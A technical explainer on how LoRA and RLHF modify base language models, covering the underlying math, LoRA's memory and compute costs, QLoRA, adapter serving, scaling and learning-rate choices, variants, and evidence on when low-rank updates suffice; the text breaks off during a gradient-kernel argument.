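# LoRA and RLHF: how each works and what each does to a base language model

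## What is a base model, and which part of changing it do LoRA and RLHF each handle?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are techniques for changing a language model after its first, long round of training. LoRA alters a network's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes, using relatively few computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). RLHF sets the goal for changing the weights, using people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

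Both techniques start from an existing model, usually a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training is called pretraining, and everything a developer does to the model afterwards is called post-training.

### What a base model computes

Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each input token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices. GPT-3 and most later language models use a design called the Transformer. Each of its layers has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second module that processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues count four weight matrices in the attention module and two in the other.

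After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the computation again.

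### Why it continues text and does not reliably answer

That procedure treats a question like any other string. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of a prompt asking for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, then similar requests for relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was continuing the line as though it were on a random web page. Such a line could easily be part of a list of exercises there.

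Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that pretraining optimises for plausible text, and that correct answers are a by-product. Good training text is mostly correct, but they note that good textbooks also print wrong answers on purpose, to explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question could therefore continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and that would be a good prediction.

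Although pretraining optimises for predicting text rather than answering questions, there is decent evidence that base models already have much of the ability to answer. Researchers commonly get answers out of them by putting worked examples in the prompt, so that the likeliest continuation is another answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three question-and-answer pairs. Worked examples close part of the gap between a base model and one trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to that of GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time.

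The term "base model" is also used more loosely than it was in 2020. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this text often includes instructions paired with answers, and that a share of about 1% is enough to reduce the instruction training a model needs later. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of mid-training for their open model family. Training data may also contain other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule this out for the Llama and Mistral base models, and uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example. All of these still count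 as base models because the training objective never changed, but a before-and-after comparison that starts from one of them probably understates the total effect of instruction data.

### How training moves the weights

Training reduces a number called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the second of the three tokens above came next, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4.

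The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, w ← w − αg, where α is the learning rate, and repeats this on fresh text. The slope for each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, which here gives 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A step against the gradient therefore raises the second logit and lowers the other two. The chain rule of calculus carries this correction back to the weights in every layer.

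In practice most developers use a refinement, Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Both averages start at zero and so begin too small. To correct for this, at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, giving m̂ and v̂. At the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so a weight with a gradient of 5 and a weight with a gradient of 0.005 both move by about 0.001. Later, if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m averages out towards zero but v does not, so the steps shrink. Kingma and Ba's convergence proof covers only convex problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so the evidence for using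 Adam on them is experimental. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most commonly used optimisers of its kind.

Full fine-tuning continues this process from the pretrained weights, with every weight free to change. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one possible training objective. The model trains on instructions paired with good answers and learns to reproduce the answers token by token. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that SFT uses the pretraining loss but leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions. SFT also usually makes much smaller updates to the model. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. In a small exercise in the same chapter, the one-billion-parameter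 OLMo 2 base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it produces short answers and stops.

One more quantity matters for RLHF, because fine-tuning can move a model's probabilities further than anyone intended. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p has moved from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose training raises the first logit in the example from 2 to 3. The probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 0.08. The divergence of the old distribution from the new one is about 0.10. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

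### Outer products, rank and the singular value decomposition

A matrix with d rows and k columns maps a vector of k numbers to a vector of d numbers. Each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the matching row of the matrix contains the weights.

The simplest non-zero matrix is an outer product. Take two vectors, u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (3, 0, 4), and multiply every entry of u by every entry of v:

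```
         3   0   4
u vᵀ =   6   0   8
         6   0   8
```

Each row is a multiple of v and each column is a multiple of u. Applying this matrix to an input x means taking the dot product v·x, which measures how much of v the input contains, and multiplying u by the result. For x = (1, 1, 1), the dot product is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 and the output is (7, 14, 14). For x = (4, 1, −3), it is 12 + 0 − 12 = 0 and the output is zero. The matrix has rank 1, meaning that its output depends only on the input's component along v and is always a multiple of u.

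The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-r matrix is a sum of at minimum r outer products. A 3 by 3 matrix has rank at most 3. The nine entries above came from six numbers, and the saving grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

There are many ways to split a matrix into outer products. The singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one in which the pieces are perpendicular to each other and come in order of size. For the matrix above there is a single piece, and its size, the singular value, is the length of u times the length of v: 3 × 5 = 15. Now add a second outer product, of (2, 1, −2) and (0, 1, 0):

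```
 3   2   4
 6   1   8
 6  −2   8
```

This matrix has rank 2. The new vectors are perpendicular to the old ones, so the SVD returns these two pieces, with singular values 15 and 3. The first piece accounts for 225 of the 234 units of squared size, about 96%, so it is the better one to keep if only one can be kept. Researchers use the SVD on real weight updates in the same way. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a low-rank matrix can approximate the whole update with little error.

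### The restriction and the objective

Fine-tuning a base model with weights W involves choosing which updates ΔW training may produce (the parametrisation) and what score the updated model, W + ΔW, should maximise (the objective). LoRA is a choice of parametrisation. It freezes W and allows only updates of the form BA, the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the rank low. RLHF determines the objective, using a score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Hu and colleagues call LoRA "agnostic to training objective", and Ouyang and colleagues' RLHF objective would be the same whichever weights were trained.

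Much of the recent evidence comes from a method closely related to RLHF called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a separate final stage after preference training. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from a model of people's preferences.

With either kind of reward, the two choices combine freely:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
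|---|---|---|
| **Every weight may change** | Ouyang and colleagues: GPT-3 trained on labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | Ouyang and colleagues: the resulting model trained further against a reward model (RLHF) |
| **LoRA** | Hu and colleagues: GPT-3 trained to write database queries and to summarise conversations | Thinking Machines: small-rank adapters that matched full fine-tuning (RLVR) |

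The example in the last cell comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* and is not quite RLHF. *sft v rl* (2025), a commentary on it, places the argument in settings with verifiable rewards, such as maths problems. This makes no difference to the adapter in principle. The reward affects the weights only through a number attached to each answer, so a reward model can replace the checker without any change to A or B. Whether the results are equally good has to be tested, and maths results alone don't settle it.

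LoRA and RLHF are therefore not alternatives to each other, although people often ask which to use. The alternatives to LoRA are full fine-tuning and other methods that train few parameters, such as inserting small extra layers. The alternatives to RLHF are SFT, RLVR and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers often use several of these in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and trained another variant with RLVR directly on the base model.

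Some of the confusion may arise because RLHF, as usually practised, also restricts how much the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting away from its SFT version. That penalty applies to changes in output probabilities, whereas LoRA limits the rank of the weight update. Neither constraint implies the other. A rank-1 update with a large singular value can change the outputs drastically, and a full-rank update made of tiny numbers may hardly change them.

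The two choices interact in one respect, since the rank LoRA needs depends on the training objective. A demanding objective may require an update that no low-rank matrix can approximate, in which case LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that raising the rank towards its maximum on all the weight matrices roughly recovers full fine-tuning.

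## How does LoRA work, and what does it save?

LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction that runs alongside it. For an input vector x, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands those to a vector as long as Wx. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually small, and a constant α that scales the correction. The trained pair A and B is called an adapter.

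### How the adapter starts and learns

Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output h. The chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) (Bᵀg) xᵀ

At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero and only B changes. If A had also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

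For example, suppose the rank is 1, α = 1, A = (1, −1, 2) and x = (1, 1, 1), so Ax = 2. Suppose also that g is (0.5, 0, −1), so the loss would fall if the first output were lower and the third were higher. The gradient for B is (1, 0, −2), and a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves B from zero to (−0.1, 0, 0.2). The correction BAx is now (−0.2, 0, 0.4), which lowers the first output and raises the third. If g stays the same, Bᵀg is −0.25, so A has a non-zero gradient at the second step and also changes.

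While B is small, changes to A hardly affect the output. Thinking Machines points out that the effective learning rate therefore rises as B grows during training.

The program doesn't compute a gradient for W, but it still has to pass g back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. This limits how much computation LoRA can save.

### Merging and swapping

The product (α/r)BA has the same shape as W, so after training a developer can add it to W once and store the sum. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. Earlier methods that insert small extra layers slow the model down, because it has to compute those layers in sequence with the rest. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues found that a single 128-token input took 19.8 milliseconds with merged weights and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with inserted layers, depending on their design. With 32 inputs of 512 tokens at once,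 the inserted layers added only 2–3% to the time.

Merging is also reversible. To switch tasks, the developer subtracts BA and adds another adapter's product.

### Parameters and training memory

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is fewer by a factor of 256. Doubling the rank halves that factor.

The saving in training memory is much smaller than 256-fold. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the bytes that Adam needs under mixed-precision training, where the program computes with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights for the updates. The total is 16 bytes per parameter. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, still give 16 GB per billion parameters as the usual rule of thumb, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed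 Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same breakdown. For a model with 7 billion parameters, and an adapter with 0.2% as many (14 million), it works out as follows:

| | Bytes per parameter | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 2 | none | 14 GB |
| Trained weights | 2 | 14 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 28 GB | 0.06 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB | 0.06 GB |
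| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB | 0.06 GB |
| **Total** | | **112 GB** | **about 14.2 GB** |

Nearly all of the memory saving comes from not storing gradients, master copies and Adam's averages for the frozen weights. Each frozen weight still takes 2 of its original 16 bytes, so by this count LoRA can reduce memory by at most a factor of eight, however small the adapter.

The original GPT-3 figures are from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the model's 175 billion weights at two bytes each. The 1.2 TB is only about 7 bytes per parameter, so their full fine-tuning setup presumably used less memory than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. The saved checkpoint shrank far more, from 350 GB to about 35 MB. They had adapted two matrices in each of 96 layers at rank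 4, or about 19 million numbers in total.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results kept from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. These can take more memory than everything else combined. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model training on 32 sequences of roughly a thousand tokens, compared with 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser together. Checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them when needed, which cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds about a third more computation. With LoRA, every adapted layer still has to keep or recompute its input x, because the gradient for A contains x.

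Real savings can therefore fall well short of eightfold. When Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems with RLVR in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, full fine-tuning used a little over twice as much memory as LoRA. Their adapter's rank of 256 probably accounts for some of the shortfall. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-256 adapter on all of this model's matrices has 0.7 billion parameters, which would need about 11 GB at 16 bytes each.

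### Why LoRA needs two thirds of the arithmetic

Thinking Machines derives the computing cost by counting multiplications for a single N by N matrix and a single input vector. Full fine-tuning performs three operations:

1. The forward pass computes Wx, which takes N² multiplications.
2. The backward pass computes Wᵀg, the gradient that goes on to earlier layers, which takes another N².
3. The backward pass also computes the outer product of g and x, the gradient for W itself, which takes another N².

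The total is 3N². LoRA still needs the first two operations but skips the third, since W doesn't change. It adds the same three operations for A and for B. Each of these matrices has NR entries at rank R, so the addition is 3NR for each, or 6NR in all. The total is 2N² + 6NR, and dividing by 3N² gives

LoRA's share of the arithmetic = 2/3 + 2R/N

For N = 4096 and rank 8, the share is 67.1%. At rank 256 it is 79%, and at about rank 683 the saving disappears. The calculation leaves out the arithmetic of comparing positions within the attention module, which becomes significant for long texts. LoRA doesn't reduce this arithmetic, which involves no weight matrix.

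All of LoRA's savings are in the backward pass. The forward pass takes slightly more computation than it would without LoRA, because the program computes BAx as well as Wx.

LoRA's savings in arithmetic don't always save time. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which is about 25% less time per token and close to the theoretical third. Chen and colleagues, however, found that both methods took about the same time per step in their RLVR experiment. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning also involves generating answers, which uses only forward passes. Another is that the thin multiplications by A and B take longer than their small share of the arithmetic suggests. They are limited by how fast the processor can fetch numbers from memory, whereas the large multiplications by W are limited by computing speed.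 *ALTO* (2026), a system for training many adapters at once, is designed around this difference.

### QLoRA: shrinking the frozen weights

LoRA removes most of the optimiser's memory use, so the frozen weights are usually the next thing to shrink. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues' format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), places the 16 levels so that each covers about the same number of weights, which puts more levels near zero. The program splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block. If that value is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375, and the program stores the 4-bit code for the nearest level. To use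 the layer, it looks up the level, multiplies by 0.08 and performs the matrix multiplication in 16 bits. The adapter stays in 16 bits, and the program computes weight gradients only for the adapter.

The scaling constants take 32 bits per block, or 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA compresses them to 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. It also uses paged optimisers, which move Adam's averages to the computer's ordinary memory when the graphics processor (GPU) runs short of its own. Altogether, QLoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one GPU.

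QLoRA saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, because the multiplications still happen in 16 bits and converting the weights to 16 bits adds work. The frozen weights also lose some precision. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, but they made most of the direct comparisons with full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the claim that QLoRA matches it at 65 billion is largely an extrapolation.

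Dettmers and colleagues' measurements for a 7-billion-parameter model also show that a smaller adapter would save little memory. The 4-bit base model took 5,048 MB, while the adapter's weights took 26 MB. The gradients with respect to the layers' inputs took 567 MB, which checkpointing reduced to 18 MB per sequence. The researchers concluded that they could add adapters to many more matrices without using much more memory, and doing so turned out to matter for performance.

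### Serving many adapters from one model

A company that fine-tunes a model separately for each customer would normally have to store and run a full copy for each. With LoRA, the customers can share one base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB, compared with about 35 TB for 100 full copies.

Merging is of little use in this setting, because GPUs work most efficiently on large batches of requests and a merged matrix is correct for only one customer's requests. The server instead keeps the adapters unmerged. It multiplies the whole batch by W in one operation, then computes BAx for each request with that request's adapter and adds the result. *S-LoRA* (2023) used this method to serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU with a small overhead. In *LoRA Land* (2024), a public web application ran 25 fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter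 Mistral model on one GPU and loaded each adapter from storage when a request for it arrived. Common serving software such as vLLM and SGLang now supports the technique.

Hundreds of adapters still take up a lot of space. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a commercial cluster where each adapter is 2 GB, about 1% of the size of the model. Five hundred adapters need 1 TB, so each server holds only some of them and keeps those in ordinary memory until it needs them.

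### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention module in each layer. They froze the other module, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), for simplicity and to save parameters, and left adapting it to future work. They found that spreading a fixed number of parameters over more attention matrices worked better than giving one matrix a higher rank. When they adapted GPT-3 to write database queries, rank 8 on the query matrix alone reached 70.4% accuracy. Rank 4 on the query and value matrices reached 73.7%, as did rank 2 on all four attention matrices.

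Many later researchers copied the attention-only setting, but it seems to have been a poor default. When Dettmers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, adapters on only the query and value matrices performed worse than full fine-tuning. Matching it required adapters on all the weight matrices in each layer, and changing the rank made no difference.

The comparison by Thinking Machines is more informative because it controls for the number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP (0.24 billion parameters) learned clearly better than a rank-256 adapter on attention (0.25 billion), and adding attention adapters to the MLP adapter gave no further benefit. The pattern was the same in supervised fine-tuning on instructions and on written-out reasoning, and in RLVR on maths problems. Dettmers and colleagues did find a benefit from adapting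 both modules, so it is less certain that attention adapters add nothing. Thinking Machines suggests that the MLP matters more because it contains most of the weights, and the layers with the most weights tend to have the most influence on how a small amount of training changes the outputs.

This is consistent with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose attention-only adapters matched full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried, but who didn't test adapting every matrix. For a new project, doing so is the safer choice, and the memory figures above suggest that it needs little extra memory.

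### The scaling factor

BA is a sum of r outer products, each between a column of B and the matching row of A. The sum tends to grow with r, so without a correction, a higher rank would also mean a bigger update. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines found that learning curves for different ranks were so nearly identical early in training that the researchers suspected a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

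This works if α stays fixed while r varies, and Thinking Machines used α = 32 throughout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fixed α for comparing ranks, but also lists α = r and α = 2r as common settings. Those settings hold the multiplier α/r at 1 or 2, so it no longer shrinks as r grows. Chen and colleagues found that with a constant multiplier, the best learning rate roughly halves each time the rank quadruples.

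Researchers disagree about whether r is the right divisor. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks, and proves that the divisor should be √r. This variant is called rsLoRA. The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for B contains a factor of s, the multiplier in front of BA. The output multiplies B by s again, so the first step changes the output in proportion to s² times the squared length of Ax. That squared length is a sum of r terms, so s must shrink as 1/√r to keep the change steady as r grows. Adam ignores the overall size of the gradient, which removes one factor of s. The change is then proportional to s times a sum of r terms, so s must shrink as 1/r.

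### The learning rate

LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tested a range of rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The ratio was also about ten in its reinforcement learning experiments, which used verifiable rewards. The ratio may be nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, though the evidence is anecdotal. A higher rate makes sense for short runs, because B starts at zero and has less time to grow.

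Thinking Machines had no good explanation for the ratio of ten. When it tried to derive the ratio, it got the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4096 and α = 32.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the ratio depends on how the adapter is set up. They analysed how large a step can be before the layer's outputs become unstable as width and rank grow. In the usual setup, where A is random, B is zero and the multiplier is 1/r, they predict that the best learning rate does not depend on the rank and is larger than for full fine-tuning. If B is random, A is zero and the multiplier is 1, they predict that the best rate scales in the same way as for full fine-tuning. In experiments, the best rates for the second setup closely matched those for full fine-tuning on most models, in both supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The exception was RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification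 model, whose best rate was slightly lower for full fine-tuning.

A developer can therefore search for a good learning rate using LoRA on cheaper hardware, then use the same rate for full fine-tuning. The search matters especially in RLVR, where Chen and colleagues found that a poor rate reduced the final reward and made training take two to four times as long.

The theory is incomplete. It treats one adapted layer at a time and replaces Adam with a simpler rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. It also implies that, in the usual setup, the ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning grows with the square root of the model's width, but Thinking Machines found no dependence on width across its 14 models. Ten times the full fine-tuning rate is a sensible starting point for the usual setup, but it's still worth trying a few rates on either side.

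### DoRA, PiSSA and other variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. One of them, DoRA, separates the size of the weights from their direction. As *MAP* (2025) describes it, DoRA adds the low-rank update to W, scales each column of the result to a standard length, and then multiplies each column by a learned number. *ChainDoRA* (2026), which builds on DoRA, notes that developers can still merge the result into a single matrix.

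*PiSSA* (2024) changes how A and B are initialized. It takes the SVD of W, builds A and B from the largest singular values and their vectors, and freezes the rest of W. The model's outputs are initially unchanged, but training acts on the largest components of the original matrix.

The original reports of these methods claimed large gains, such as about 10% higher accuracy on school maths problems for PiSSA. Most of these gains probably came from comparing each method with plain LoRA at a learning rate that suited one better than the other. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA and PiSSA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, searching for the best rate for each method. The best results were all within 1–2% of each other.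 In one test, PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of plain LoRA's, so a comparison at a single rate could have favoured either.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found a similar pattern for LoRA+, which gives B a learning rate 16 times that of A. LoRA+ did better than plain LoRA at low learning rates, but its advantage shrank as plain LoRA approached its best rate. Lee and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and didn't include rsLoRA, so their finding may not extend to reinforcement learning or to every variant. For supervised fine-tuning, tuning plain LoRA's learning rate is probably a better use of time than switching to a variant.

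## When is a low-rank update enough, and when is it not?

LoRA's limit on rank rules out most of the updates that full fine-tuning could make. Whether this matters depends on how much a base model has to change to learn a new task. Almost all of the evidence below comes from supervised training.

### Training in random subspaces

The idea that training needs few free parameters is older than LoRA. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks that could move only within a small random subspace of their possible weights. They wrote the weights as

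θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension of a problem is, roughly, the smallest d at which training finds a solution.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move without breaking any of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

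Real tasks rarely have exact solutions, so Li and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A network with 199,210 weights reached that threshold on handwritten digits at a dimension of about 750. Across 20 networks that differed 24-fold in size, the dimension needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. Memorising randomly shuffled labels for 50,000 images took far more dimensions, 190,000 in a larger network.

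Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. It needed 774 for a similar task with about 100 times as many training examples. BERT-Base, a smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. The researchers also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on, so a better-pretrained model seems to have less left to learn.

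These numbers are rough. The 90% threshold is lenient, because if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as a solution. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) also points out that such estimates depend on the tolerance and the optimiser, so they aren't the true dimension.

More importantly for LoRA, having few parameters is different from having low rank. Moving the weights along a single random direction takes only one parameter, but it typically changes every matrix by a full-rank amount. A rank-1 update to one 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom. The results on intrinsic dimension therefore don't imply that low-rank updates are enough. They inspired Hu and colleagues to form that hypothesis, which they tested separately.

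### Three tests on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues first varied the rank. They used WikiSQL, the database-query task, and MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Attention matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL | Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
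| WikiSQL | All four | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | Query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI | Query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI | All four | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

With two or more matrices adapted, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64. It also roughly matched or beat full fine-tuning, which scored 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. But rank 1 is less restrictive than it sounds in a model this large, because adapting the query and value matrices in all 96 layers still trains 4.7 million parameters.

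In the second test, Hu and colleagues compared the directions that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 had learned. They took the SVD of each A and measured the overlap between the leading directions on a scale from 0 to 1. The top direction overlapped by more than 0.5, but the others did not. Hu and colleagues concluded that the top direction is the most useful and that the rest may be mostly noise, which would explain why rank 1 works. The task may instead have many equally good solutions, as in the toy example with its 990 spare directions, so two adapters could learn different directions that are all useful.

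The third test compared ΔW with W for the query matrix in layer 48. Hu and colleagues measured a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. W had a size of 61.95, and a rank-4 ΔW had a size of 6.91. The part of W that lies along ΔW's four directions had a size of 0.32, compared with 21.67 for W's own four strongest directions and 0.02 for random ones.

ΔW therefore acts along directions that are weak in W and appears to amplify them about 21 times (6.91/0.32). Hu and colleagues think the adapter may be strengthening features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. If so, it makes sense that a few directions are enough, since the adapter doesn't have to build the features from nothing.

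This suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning works by amplification. A small denominator can make the ratio large, and an update of the same size in random directions would have a ratio of about 350. The better evidence is that W's component along ΔW's directions was 16 times its component along random ones. The amplification factor also depends heavily on the rank. At rank 64 it was less than 2, because ΔW's size was 3.57 and W's component along its directions was 1.90. A more direct test would be to strengthen the weak directions without training and see whether the model gets better at the task.

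Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they say that if a task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than LoRA with a small rank.

### Why LoRA starts out like full fine-tuning

The gradient-kernel argument gives a reason to expect that LoRA will not be slow to find a good low-rank update if one exists, at least early in training.

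Suppose a model takes a small gradient step on training example j. Its output f on another example i changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' gradients:

K(i, j) = ∇f_i · ∇f_j

The gradient kernel is the table of these values for every pair of examples. As long as the weights have moved too little to change the gradients much, the kernel determines how training on each example affects all the others. Two training methods with the same kernel will therefore change the model's outputs in the same way.

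The gradient for a single weight matrix is the outer product of g, the gradient at the layer's output, and the input x. With LoRA, only B's gradient counts at the first step, and it contains Ax in place of x. The matrix's contributions to the kernel are therefore

full fine-tuning: (g_i · g_j)(x_i · x_j)

LoRA: (α/r)² (g_i · g_j)(Ax_i · Ax_j)

Because A is random, it approximately preserves dot products, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can compensate for. The typical error, as a fraction of the product of the two vectors' lengths, shrinks as 1/√r, from about 25% at rank 16 to about 6% at rank 256.

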